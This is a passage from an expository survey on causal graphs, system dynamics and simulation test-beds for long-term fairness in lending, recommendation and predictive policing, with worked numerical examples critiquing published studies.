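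In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) use the equations to search for a decision rule. They first estimate how people respond to decisions, then compute a fixed rule that leads from any starting point to a chosen long-term state. The method assumes that these responses stay the same while the rule is in use.

Simulations like these can also go wrong because the graph is wrong. In the lecture *Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Zemel (2019), one of Creager's co-authors, distinguishes this from having the right graph with the wrong equations, and warns that causal assumptions often cannot be tested. The multi-round tests changed only the equations. In all of them, a refusal left the applicant's score unchanged, so they could not show what would happen if being refused a loan made people less able to repay the next one.

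## What loop diagrams and causal graphs can each express

If being refused a loan makes people less able to repay the next one, a causal loop diagram can show this feedback with one arrow from refusals to the ability to repay and another back. A causal graph normally cannot contain both arrows because it has to be acyclic, meaning that following its arrows never leads back to the starting point. This rule keeps the equations solvable, because a computer works through them in order, and if two variables each depend on the other, neither can come first.

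### Unrolling a loop in time

Modellers avoid breaking the rule against cycles by drawing a separate copy of each variable for every period. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, an introduction to the method, defines a node as a variable at a specific point in time, so only instantaneous cycles break the rule. The table shows the two lending loops from *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) unrolled in monthly steps.

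| Loop diagram | Unrolled causal graph |
|---|---|
| credit score → (+) loans received | score this month → loans this month |
| loans received → (+) borrowers | loans this month → borrowers *next* month |
| borrowers → (+) payments made | borrowers this month → payments this month |
| borrowers → (+) loan defaults | borrowers this month → defaults this month |
| payments made → (+) credit score | payments this month → score *next* month |
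| loan defaults → (−) credit score | defaults this month → score *next* month |
| no arrow | borrowers this month → borrowers *next* month |
| no arrow | score this month → score *next* month |

Only the arrows that lead into a stock, here the number of borrowers or their average score, cross into the next month. Every feedback loop in system dynamics contains at least one stock, so every loop has an arrow that leads to next month's copy instead of back to the start. A computer that runs a stock and flow model step by step is therefore already working through an acyclic graph.

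The unrolled graph can still show a reinforcing loop. Suppose the woman with a score of 610, who faces a cut-off of 620, would repay every loan and gain 75 points each time. Without intervention, the bank refuses her every year and her score stays at 610. If the modeller overrides only the first decision, she has 685 points after one year, passes the cut-off unaided, and has 760 after two. The effect of that single intervention grows from 75 points to 150.

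### When the time steps are too coarse

Unrolling a loop works if no variable affects its own causes within the same period. Yearly records often violate this. A woman who applies to several lenders in one month loses a few credit score points with each application, which affects the next lender's decision. In a yearly table, her score and her refusals each depend on the other within the same row. Daily records, if available, would separate them. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) describes a medical case in which obesity can lead to diabetes, but severe diabetes can also cause weight loss or prompt doctors to treat a patient's weight. To estimate effects in both directions, researchers would need repeated measurements, especially of weight.

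Finer time steps don't help when people act on what they expect. A borrower who thinks he will soon lose his job may run up debt beforehand, so his debt today partly reflects a default that has not happened yet. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) presents a method that must assume no such feedback occurs just before the treatment. If that assumption fails, adjusting for the recorded history may not remove the confounding, because nobody recorded what people expected.

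### Models that keep the cycle

Some researchers allow cycles instead of unrolling them. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, worked out a general theory of such models. For example, suppose a bank raises its interest rate when defaults rise, and higher interest causes more defaults. With both rates in per cent,

- interest rate = 4 + 0.5 × default rate
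- default rate = 2 + interest rate

The only solution is an interest rate of 10% and a default rate of 12%. If the bank starts at 8%, defaults reach 10%, the bank moves to 9%, defaults reach 11%, and the two rates gradually approach the solution. The cyclic model gives only the solution and omits these steps. Bongers and colleagues note that one can derive such a model from the equilibrium states of a system of differential equations.

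An acyclic model always has exactly one solution for each draw of the chance terms. A cyclic one may have none or several, and an intervention can turn a well-behaved model into one of these. Suppose that each point of interest now adds two points of defaults, but a debt-relief scheme takes one of them away:

- default rate = 2 + 2 × interest rate − relief
- relief = interest rate

The solution is still 10% and 12%. If the government abolishes the scheme, relief is zero, and substituting the default rate into the bank's equation gives "interest rate = 5 + interest rate". No interest rate satisfies this equation, so the cyclic model produces no answer. In a simulation over time, the interest rate would climb by five points a round until borrowers or the bank gave up.

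Even a unique solution can be ambiguous. The original pair of equations can be rearranged as

- interest rate = default rate − 2
- default rate = 2 × interest rate − 8

These also give 10% and 12%, but if they were the causal equations, a point of interest would add two points of defaults instead of one. *Identification and Inference of Bi-directional Causal Effects in Mendelian Randomization* (2026), which studies how two traits affect each other, resolves this ambiguity by assuming that the product of the two effects is below one in absolute value. The product is 0.5 in the original pair and 2 in the rearranged pair, where any small disturbance would grow. The assumption is reasonable for a system at rest, but a lending market in a downward spiral is not at rest.

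*Bidirectional causal inference for binary outcomes in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2026) uses a pair of instrumental variables to estimate both effects when something unrecorded influences both variables. Each instrument shifts one variable without directly affecting the other. The paper deals with yes-or-no outcomes, but the lending example shows the idea. If the bank's own borrowing costs add a point to its interest rate, the solution moves to 12% interest and 14% defaults. Both have risen by two points, so a point of interest adds one point of defaults. If a factory closure instead adds a point to defaults, the solution moves to 11% interest and 14% defaults. Interest has risen half as much as defaults, so a point of defaults adds half a point of interest.

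A cycle can also go undetected in data. Everett and Fischer (2020), in *Cycles in Causal Learning*, prove that if the joint distribution of two variables equals the product of each one's distribution given the other, the variables are independent. That factorization is a narrow definition of a cycle, and in the lending example the two rates would normally move together. But some balancing loops do produce no correlation. For example, X and Y are uncorrelated if a one-point increase in X raises Y by half a point, a one-point increase in Y lowers X by half a point, and independent random disturbances of equal variance affect each.

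For long-term fairness, the main drawback of a cyclic model is that it omits how the system changes on its way to equilibrium. When the bank in the earlier example doubled the length of its loans, defaults halved at first and then climbed back over several decades. An equilibrium model would show no change in defaults.

### What each drawing leaves out

The signs in a loop diagram are easy to misread. A plus sign on the arrow from loans to borrowers means that if the bank makes fewer loans, it will have fewer borrowers than it would have had otherwise. The number of borrowers can still rise. If the bank starts with 200 borrowers, makes 100 new loans in a year and loses 40 borrowers, it ends with 260. If it makes only 80 new loans, it ends with 240, which is more than it started with but fewer than 260. Schaffernicht (2007), in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, discusses the same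 problem with birth rates and population. Schaffernicht, who found that students strongly prefer the simpler but wrong definition, that the two variables move in the same direction, would ban loop diagrams from teaching.

A signed arrow also provides no rule for estimating an effect. In the earlier example with steady jobs, the repayment rate in the bank's records is too high for applicants as a whole, and the conventions of loop diagrams would not reveal this. In a causal graph, the backdoor criterion identifies job status as a variable to adjust for. If the bank never recorded job status, a double-headed arrow can mark the hidden common cause.

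The word "causal" has a weaker meaning in a loop diagram than in a causal graph. *Long drives and red tape*, which maps rural veterans' access to primary care, explains that the word refers to the direction of a relationship as the participants understand it and does not imply formal causal inference.

Causal graphs are poor at showing accumulation. An arrow from this month's loans to next month's borrowers could mean that the bank adds the two numbers, multiplies them or does something else. The equations behind the graph can specify this, but the graph itself doesn't show which variables are stocks.

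Long delays make the graph unwieldy too. A missed payment can stay on a credit report for seven years, so in monthly steps each month's defaults may need arrows to 84 later scores. Over a 20-year simulation, the five variables in the table become 1,200 nodes. A computer can repeat one month's pattern, but the full drawing would be too large to discuss with a loan officer.

Compartmental diagrams, which epidemiologists have used for nearly a century, are a compromise between loop diagrams and causal graphs. They divide a population into boxes, such as people with and without a disease, and show the flows between them. *Compartmental Model Diagrams as Causal Representations in Relation to DAGs* uses the effect of type 2 diabetes on dementia to show that these diagrams can represent confounding and other concepts from causal graphs. According to the paper, they can also depict feedback cycles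 explicitly. A lending model could similarly keep separate stocks of borrowers with and without steady jobs.

### Do loops make a model more causal?

Structural causal models can express feedback when they are unrolled over time, as Creager and colleagues showed by simulating a lending loop. Martin and colleagues, writing in the same year, say that the emphasis on feedback distinguishes system dynamics from other causal modelling approaches, including structural causal models. This is a fair description of what modellers in each tradition usually look for, but not of what the equations can express. Adding a loop to a model does not make its arrows more accurate. If a modeller has mistaken a correlation for an effect, the simulation repeats that error on each pass through the loop.

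Lam goes further and puts loops at the top of a new "causal hierarchy". Judea Pearl's hierarchy runs from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Lam keeps association as the first layer and assigns it to machine learning and prediction. His second layer, "acyclic causation", merges Pearl's other two and is useful for control. His third, "cyclic causation", is the domain of system dynamics and simulation. The layers are a useful guide to what each field does, but the third does not answer harder causal questions than the second. A bank cannot use a loop diagram to work out whether a particular woman would have repaid, and an unrolled causal model can also simulate feedback.

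*Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)* (2017) argued that much of causal inference had ignored feedback and change over time, and suggested that transport modellers could bring causal inference and system dynamics researchers together. Lam's proposal, first posted in 2024 and included in the proceedings of a system dynamics conference in 2025, applies the idea to fairness. Lam draws one problem as a block diagram of a machine-learning model, as a causal graph and as a loop diagram. In the causal graph, a protected attribute such as race affects creditworthiness, which affects the applicant's data, the decision and the outcome. Lam then adds an arrow from the outcome back to creditworthiness, and says he is temporarily breaking the rules because this creates a cycle. He could have avoided the cycle by drawing the arrow to next year's creditworthiness.

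His more original idea is to draw political disagreements as graphs. Suppose two groups differ in average creditworthiness. People who attribute the gap to behaviour and people who attribute it to unfair circumstances judge the same lending rules in opposite ways:

| Belief about the gap | Rule that ignores race | Rule that uses race to offset the gap |
|---|---|---|
| It reflects behaviour | Fair | Reverse discrimination |
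| It reflects unfair circumstances | Covert discrimination | Fair |

The drawings show where the two sides disagree. But for each rule, both sides draw the same arrows and only colour them differently, to mark where they see bias. The two versions therefore predict the same data, so no experiment could decide between them. To make the dispute empirical, a researcher would have to draw circumstances and behaviour as separate causes of creditworthiness and estimate the effect of each.

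Lam then uses a loop diagram to argue that the effects of these policies can reverse over time. In the short term, a rule that ignores race preserves the leading group's advantage, while affirmative action equalises decisions. In the long term, he expects the gap to close under the rule that ignores race, because the leading group's success runs into limits. Under affirmative action, he expects dependence on outside help to hurt the disadvantaged group. He applies this argument to racial disparities in the United States and concludes that affirmative action may have reinforced them.

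The reversal is only a hypothesis, because the diagram has no equations and Lam neither simulates it nor estimates any arrow from data. He adds the loops that produce the reversal only when he turns to the long term, so the result comes from his assumptions about which loops dominate. Determining the direction of the effect requires numbers, because extra loans can either help or harm a disadvantaged group, as in Liu and colleagues' lending model.

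### Can race or gender be a cause?

All of Lam's causal graphs begin with a node for a protected attribute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that such a node rests on a mistake about what social groups are. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. In Pearl's graph of the case, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department, and the direct effect stands for intentional discrimination. The objection runs as follows:

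1. A causal graph is modular. Each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so changing one leaves the others as they were.
2. The graph therefore treats sex as an individual trait that would keep its meaning and its other effects even if men and women applied to the same departments.
3. But sex as a social category partly consists of such patterns. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that people associate mathematics with men.
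4. Changing these patterns changes the category, and nobody can assume that the new category would have the old effects.
5. An effect of sex calculated with department choice held fixed therefore need not reveal whether admissions are discriminatory in the world as it is.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend with an analogy. Belief in the Pope's infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it would be odd to call that belief one of Catholicism's effects. They also argue that rejecting women is a different kind of wrong from rejecting people with attached earlobes because earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobe discrimination would become a recognisable injustice.

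Unrolling the graph over time solves only part of this problem. If more women study mathematics this year, people may associate the subject less with men in ten years, and a modeller can draw that effect as an arrow from this year to the later one. But a category exists at the same time as the parts that make it up, so no time step separates them.

Pearl replied to earlier critics of modularity that a theorist can posit an intervention that nobody could physically carry out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that feasibility isn't their concern. In their example, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, so it is confused to ask how the "water" would then behave. A better reply than Pearl's is to ask which features are constitutive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann set aside how to decide this, and without an answer it is unclear whether a low credit score, for example, is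 an effect of race in America or part of what constitutes it.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) criticizes a related idea, counterfactual fairness. Matt Kusner and co-authors call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Applying this test to race requires saying what changes when a person's race changes. Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, it makes little sense to switch it for one person and keep the rest of that person's life the same. They reject the third view, that race is a set of biological traits, as scientifically outdated. They also argue that nobody has a neutral way to choose which other facts about the person should stay fixed. They propose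 a list of questions for designers to answer openly before using such counterfactuals.

Kusner and co-authors suggested intervening on *perceived* race instead. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not agree on how they perceive race either. But for one narrow purpose, the proposal works better than they acknowledge. Lam mentions an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers the same résumés under Black-sounding or white-sounding names, and found that employers discriminated against applicants with Black-sounding names. The researchers manipulated the name, and its effect on employers is real whatever race is. Explaining why that effect is unjust does require an account of race, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would insist.

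The objection is weaker against simulations of lending rules. In their stock and flow model, Martin and colleagues change the loan policy and never ask what would happen if a member of group B belonged to group A. Creager and colleagues draw an arrow from group to credit score, but they also intervene only on the rules of the bank or credit bureau.

The worry about modularity still applies in another form. If poor access to credit is part of what puts group B at a disadvantage, a policy that improves access for years should change the group's chance of repaying, and perhaps also how employers and landlords treat the group. Martin and colleagues hold the chance of repayment fixed, while Zhang and Hosoi account for the first effect by letting it respond to lending. To account for the change in treatment, a modeller would have to represent what membership of the group means to other people,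 and neither lending model has a variable for that.

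## Simulation test-beds for long-term fairness

Each of those lending models was built to make a single argument, whereas a test-bed is simulation software that other researchers can reuse. They put in a decision rule, such as a bank's lending cut-off, run it on a simulated population for many rounds, and then try another rule on the same population. An environment model determines how the population responds, mainly through a response function, which is a formula for how a decision changes a person's circumstances or behaviour. Researchers also choose a measure, such as the gap between two groups' credit scores, and track it over the whole run. Two teams can start with the same rule and the same credit data but reach opposite conclusions because they chose different response functions or measures.

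### More loans and lower scores

Google released an early test-bed in 2020. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes it as a loop between an agent and an environment. In the lending example, the agent is a bank and the environment is its applicants, who may apply again after their scores change.

The team compared a bank that only maximised profit with one that also had to meet equal opportunity in every round. The equal opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. That group received far more loans, but more of them ended in default, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under the profit-seeking bank. Srinivasan does not say which policy is better, because the group is better off by one measure and worse off by the other.

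The simulation also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round but still violate it overall. The invented figures below count only applicants who would repay.

| | Group A: would repay | Group A: approved | Group B: would repay | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Both years | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 82 (82%) |

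The rates match in each year, but most of group A's good applicants applied in the year the bank was strict. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which can arise whenever the mix of applicants changes over time, and a feedback loop causes that change.

The team also simulated college admissions and the allocation of limited attention among several places. Analyzing a single step was incomplete in those cases too.

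### 768 versions of a bank

A test-bed gives one answer for each set of assumptions, and nobody knows which set is right. She and colleagues designed FairSense to run many sets and find out which assumptions and design choices matter most, a procedure called sensitivity analysis. In the lending case they varied five settings:

| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Lending rule | 2: maximise profit, with or without equal opportunity |
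| Weight of a default in the bank's profit calculation | 8, from −10 to −3 |
| Points gained by repaying | 4, from 8 to 20 |
| Points lost by defaulting | 4, from 16 to 40 |
| Way in which scores shift | 3: "expected", "normal" and "aggressive" |

Together these make 2 × 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 configurations. FairSense simulates each one repeatedly and records every run as a "trace" of the population and the decisions at each step. It stops when

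1.96 × s / (m × √n) < 0.05,

where n is the number of runs, m the average unfairness across them, and s their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10% of the average, 16 runs are enough. The lending case took 6,844 runs, or about nine per configuration.

FairSense then fits a regression that predicts unfairness from individual settings and pairs of settings. The choice of lending rule explained about 77% of the variance in unfairness across the 768 results, and profit maximising was the fairer rule. The weight of a default and its combination with the lending rule each explained another 9%.

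The second case imitates NarxCare, software that scores American patients' risk of opioid misuse. Doctors and pharmacists see the score before they prescribe or dispense. A patient who gets too little pain relief may visit more doctors, and the software counts extra prescribers as a warning sign. She et al. ran 168 configurations on hospital records and measured the gap in average predicted risk between men and women. On average, the gap rose from 0.25% to 2.86%. The type of predictive model, either a collection of decision trees or a neural network, explained about 97% of the variance because the other settings made almost no difference. The trees did worse, but the regression puts the difference at only about one percentage point of risk.

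The third case simulated predictive policing in 105 configurations, using artificially generated crimes. The software sent extra patrols to the 50 places with the highest predicted crime, and police discovered 80% to 100% of crimes in those hotspots and 20% to 50% elsewhere. The average difference in police coverage between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The discovery rate outside hotspots explained about 69% of the variance, with higher rates making policing more even, while the rate inside hotspots explained about 5%.

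The ranges that the team tested help explain this contrast. If police discover 90% of crimes in hotspots, raising discovery elsewhere from 20% to 50% cuts the ratio of the hotspot rate to the rate elsewhere from 4.5 to 1.8. If they discover 35% elsewhere, raising discovery in hotspots from 80% to 100% only increases the ratio from 2.3 to 2.9. A wider range for hotspots would have given that setting more weight, so the ranking of the settings by percentage holds only within the ranges tested.

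Running every configuration can be slow, taking almost five days in the policing case. FairSense can instead run a small subset in which every pair of values appears at least once. For lending, 33 configurations gave a similar ranking in six minutes, while running all 768 took 2.3 hours.

### A bank that starts out unequal

The finding that profit maximising is fairer depends on how FairSense measures unfairness. For the sensitivity analysis of lending, She and colleagues took the largest gap in approval rates during a run and subtracted the gap at the start. Suppose two banks begin with different gaps:

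| | Gap at launch | Largest gap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking bank | 40 points | 40 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity bank | 20 points | 22.5 points | 2.5 points |

The profit-seeking bank gets the better result, although its approval rates are always much further apart. These starting gaps are invented, but the 2.5-point difference comes from the regression. The published results include average starting gaps for opioids and policing, which are close to zero, but not for lending.

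In the regression under equal opportunity, a typical change in the weight of a default shifts the result by 0.85 percentage points, and a typical change in the default penalty shifts it by 0.34. Both effects almost vanish under profit maximising. The increase can never be negative, because the largest gap is taken over a period that includes launch. If the profit-seeking bank's gap was rarely much larger than at launch, its increase would stay near zero whatever the other settings were, which would explain the weak effects.

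Subtracting the initial gap makes sense for a developer who has checked the system at launch and wants to know what that check missed. But it supports only the claim that the gap *grows* less under profit maximising. Deciding which bank is fairer in the long run also requires knowing the size of the gap at the end.

The ranking may also change with the quantity measured. When She and colleagues looked for the best compromises between fairness and profit, they found no evident conflict between profit and limiting the increase in the approval gap, but profit did conflict with keeping the gap in credit scores small. They cite Liu and colleagues' proof that equal opportunity can harm a disadvantaged group as support for their result. That proof concerns the change in scores after one round, so it cannot confirm a result about approval rates over many rounds.

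### When refused groups stop applying

In the FairSense lending case, refused applicants keep reapplying. Palit and colleagues drop this assumption in Eutopia, a simulated lending market with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. The applicants' starting wealth comes from an American income dataset, in which men are better off. Each person has a fixed risk of default between 5% and 25%, with the same spread in both groups. The lender charges 18% interest and breaks even at a default risk of about 15%. Repaying a loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth, while a refusal or a default leaves the applicant's wealth unchanged.

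Approvals encourage more applications from the same group for a short time, and wealthier groups apply more often. Before the effect of recent approvals, a group's applications per person are proportional to

max(0.5, 2 × (1 + 2 × (w − 1))),

where w is the group's average wealth divided by the average for both groups. If men are 25% above that average and women 25% below it, the formula gives 3 for men and 1 for women. Men therefore get three times as many loans even from a lender that approves everyone. Their wealth then grows faster, which widens the difference in applications.

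The minimum of 0.5 stops this process once men apply ten or eleven times as often as women. In a test with a lender that approved everyone, men's wealth grew 10.2 times as much as women's, so that number largely follows from the formula.

Palit and colleagues then trained lenders that learn by trial and error. Some aimed for equal opportunity and others for parity of outcomes, defined as equal average wealth. Each aim had three versions. One penalised the gap between the groups, one favoured the worse-off group, and one maximised the total for both. The table shows the lenders that took the population's response into account.

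| Lender's aim | Profit (profit-only lender = 100%) | Wealth gap, in thousands of dollars | Men's wealth gain ÷ women's | Never got a loan (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | 1,181 | 4.67 | – |
| Opportunity: penalise the gap | 99% | 1,087 | 3.98 | 24%, 21% |
| Opportunity: favour the worse-off | 90% | 208 | 1.23 | 26%, 15% |
| Opportunity: maximise the total | 90% | 535 | 1.78 | 25%, 17% |
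| Outcomes: penalise the gap, fixed weight | 65% | 47 | 1.05 | 1%, 1% |
| Outcomes: penalise the gap, adjustable weight | 17% | 72 | 1.06 | 0%, 0% |
| Outcomes: favour the worse-off | 17% | 3,082 | 0.10 | 0%, 0% |
| Outcomes: maximise the total | 63% | 1,956 | 0.14 | 6%, 0% |

Under equal opportunity, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan. The lender soon approved good applicants from both groups at similar rates, so the fairness requirement no longer affected its decisions and it went back to maximising profit. In the version that penalised the gap, the lender approved 65% of applications from each group, but men submitted almost four times as many as women. By the end, men had received an average of 318 loans each and women 80. In all three versions, the share of women who got a loan in a given period rose at first and then declined.

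Parity of outcomes avoids this, because the wealth gap keeps reopening and the lender has to keep responding. But it worked only when the lender penalised the gap. When the lender favoured the worse-off group, it helped women until they overtook men. By then it approved almost everyone, so it could do little more to help the men, who applied less and less.

The cost of parity is also uncertain because it depends on how the weight on fairness is set. Palit and colleagues say that parity keeps two thirds of the maximum profit, but that figure comes from a version with a fixed weight that they chose themselves, while the equal opportunity lenders adjusted their weights automatically. With an automatic weight, the outcome lender's profit was 1.30 million in the model's units instead of 4.91 million.

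Some of the small wealth gaps are also misleading. They are gaps between averages over ten runs, so a run in which men end up ahead can cancel out one in which women do. For the outcome lender with the adjustable weight, the gap between the averages was 72, but the gap within a single run averaged 252. The problem is worst for the equal opportunity lender that favoured the worse-off group, whose gap of 208 has a standard deviation of 1,329.

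Parity also depended on how strongly people responded. When the team doubled both the wealth gained from a loan and the encouragement from an approval, the average gap in a single run rose from 252 to 1,201, and only some runs kept the groups close together. (They tested only the version with the adjustable weight.)

Even the equal opportunity lenders had information that a real bank lacks, because Eutopia adjusts their weights using a hidden label that marks who is creditworthy, including among applicants they refused. In their work on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lenders without this information. Fairness-aware learners that ignored the missing outcomes behaved much like a learner with no fairness goal. A method that accounted for the missing outcomes came as close to equal opportunity as a lender that could see every outcome.

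### Applicants who watch their friends

In Eutopia, people respond to what happens to their group as a whole. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, a preliminary workshop paper by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates loan applicants who each have ten contacts, eight of them from the same group. An applicant who could repay leaves after two refusals in a row, or after one if the bank refuses the applicant's own group more often than the other among these contacts. Applicants who could not have repaid leave after their first refusal.

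The bank maximises accuracy, either freely or under one of three fairness rules. Besides the two familiar ones, there is a causal rule under which a person's chance of approval at a chosen future step must not depend on their group. After five steps the results were as follows:

| Fairness rule | Accuracy | Still applying | Gap between groups in share still applying | Long-term unfairness (0 = fair) |
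|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 15.0% | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Equal opportunity | 69.0% | 22.4% | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Demographic parity | 68.5% | 18.0% | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Causal rule | 68.3% | 24.2% | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

Without a fairness rule, the disadvantaged group left much faster, and the gap reached 26.6 points by the second step. These departures made the bank look fairer than if everyone had stayed, because many of the people it treated badly were no longer counted. Demographic parity and equal opportunity kept the groups' departure rates closer together but scored worse on long-term unfairness.

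The causal rule's success is not very surprising, because both the rule and the measure of long-term unfairness come from the same earlier paper and concern how group membership affects decisions several steps ahead. The other two rules have different aims. The simulation also raises one group's features by 1.0 at every step and the other's by only 0.2, whatever the bank decides. Part of the long-term unfairness therefore comes from this built-in drift, which a rule based only on the current step cannot take into account. Dankloff and colleagues plan to vary the number and mix of contacts, which they kept fixed.

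### Shoppers and listeners

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on the music site Last.fm. They used eight recommender systems, which suggest products or songs, and retrained each one every simulated month. They varied the adoption rate, the chance that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing independently, from 0 to 100%.

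At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly across artists. The effect on Amazon was weaker and depended on the recommender. But within each run, individual diversity fell month after month, at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the gain in diversity illusory.

That conclusion goes too far. Diversity did decline over time in the model, but the recommender need not have caused it, because diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a recommendation. Users' independent choices also form a reinforcing loop, since 40% of the items a user considers are past favourites and another 40% are generally popular. Measuring the recommender's effect requires comparing runs with and without it at the same date, and on Last.fm that comparison still favours the recommender.

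Purchases across all shoppers became less diverse. On Amazon, one recommender raised the concentration of purchases from 0.71 to 0.95 as adoption rose from zero to 100%. On this scale, 0 means all products sell equally, and values near 1 mean a few products take almost all sales.

### Why the lending results disagree

The lending simulations give different verdicts on equal opportunity:

| Simulation | What a default costs the borrower | Who keeps applying | Length | Equal opportunity compared with no fairness rule |
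|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 150 points | Everyone | One round | Similar change in scores |
| Srinivasan | A lower score | Everyone | Many rounds | Wider score gap, but more loans |
| She and colleagues | 16 to 40 points | Everyone | Many rounds | Approval gap grows by 2.5 points more |
| Palit and colleagues | Nothing | Poorer and refused groups apply less | 3,000 episodes of 200 steps | Similar wealth gap if the lender penalises unequal approval |
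| Dankloff and colleagues | Weaker features | Many leave after a refusal | Five steps | More long-term unfairness, but more even departures |

The first two rows may differ because a loss too small to notice in one round can add up over many rounds. The third row points the same way as the second, but it shows growth in the approval gap, a measure that favours a bank that starts with unequal approval rates.

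Srinivasan's results differ from those of Palit and colleagues mainly because the simulations use different response functions. In ML-fairness-gym, a bank can harm people by lending to them, because defaults lower their scores. In Eutopia, a loan either makes the borrower richer or leaves their wealth unchanged, so lending to nearly everyone can hurt only the lender. Palit and colleagues describe their equal opportunity result as a case of the "delayed impact" that Liu and colleagues found. But the borrowers in Liu and colleagues' model lose points by defaulting, whereas women in Eutopia fall behind because they apply less often. If defaulting in Eutopia reduced the borrower's wealth, lending to almost everyone might no longer coincide with parity of outcomes.

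The response function can even change whether fairness rules in general help or harm. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) presents a lending model in which maximising profit drives the groups apart, while any rule that enforces equal treatment, as the paper defines it, makes them converge. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues show how such opposite results can arise. In their model, a loan affects whether a person can repay the next one. It may help people become qualified, or leave them less motivated to stay qualified.

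Suppose that 60% of refused applicants in group A and 50% in group B will be able to repay next time, and that getting a loan raises or lowers this chance by 20 percentage points. A profit-seeking bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, while demographic parity requires it to approve 50% of each.

| Effect of a loan | Bank's rule | Able to repay next time, A | Able to repay next time, B | Gap |
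|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 points | Profit | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| +20 points | Demographic parity | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| −20 points | Profit | 48% | 42% | 6 points |
| −20 points | Demographic parity | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The same fairness rule narrows the gap between groups if loans help borrowers and widens it if loans harm them. Zhang and colleagues prove a long-run version of this for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Their proof assumes that equally qualified people in the two groups have similar scores and that the system can settle in only one state. If scores are distributed differently in the two groups, a fairness rule can create a gap between groups that would otherwise have ended up equal.

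Zhang and colleagues also simulated decisions to imprison people based on their predicted risk of reoffending, with 125 sets of responses for each of four types. For one type, reoffending rates swung back and forth indefinitely in 29% of the sets. In those cases, a comparison between two rules could depend on when the researcher stopped the simulation.

A bank choosing between these lending results would need to know how its own applicants respond and whether the responses differ between groups. Zhang and colleagues warn that these responses can be extremely hard to measure, and that in some cases a small change in them reverses the conclusion.

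## Predictive policing, where simulations disagree

Simulations of predictive policing depend just as heavily on guesses about how people respond, but researchers can check some of these guesses against surveys and field studies. Nobody has a complete record of crime, so a modeller has to choose a stand-in for its true pattern and then decide which crimes reach the police's data. The modeller also has to decide whether patrols uncover more crime, prevent some, do both or do neither, and what counts as bias. Researchers made these choices differently in studies of Oakland, Bogotá, Kent and Baltimore, and they reached different conclusions about who gets too many patrols and why.

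All four use the algorithm of PredPol, an American company, or something close to it. The software divides a city into small squares and marks those with the highest predicted crime for extra patrols. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the predicted rate of crime in a square as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

μ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the past crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. θ is the expected number of further crimes each one sets off, and ω determines how fast this effect fades. Seismologists use similar formulas for aftershocks. If θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary immediately adds 0.02 crimes a day to the predicted rate, and this increase halves about every week. Crimes that nobody reports or detects do not raise the predicted rate.

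### Oakland: police records and a drug survey

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users live. They made this estimate by combining a 2011 national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use varied little across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

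They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although all groups used drugs about equally. The hypothetical patrols added nothing to the records, so the disparity came from the original records and not from feedback.

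In a second run, Lum and Isaac added feedback by increasing recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols. Compared with the first run, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the targeted squares relative to the rest. But this feedback is mild. If the 20% applies to the original records, as the description suggests, a square with 10 recorded crimes a month has 12 for as long as it remains a target, and the increase does not compound to 14.4 and then 17.3. The urn model of Ensign and colleagues has no such ceiling, because more patrols always lead to more discoveries in that model.

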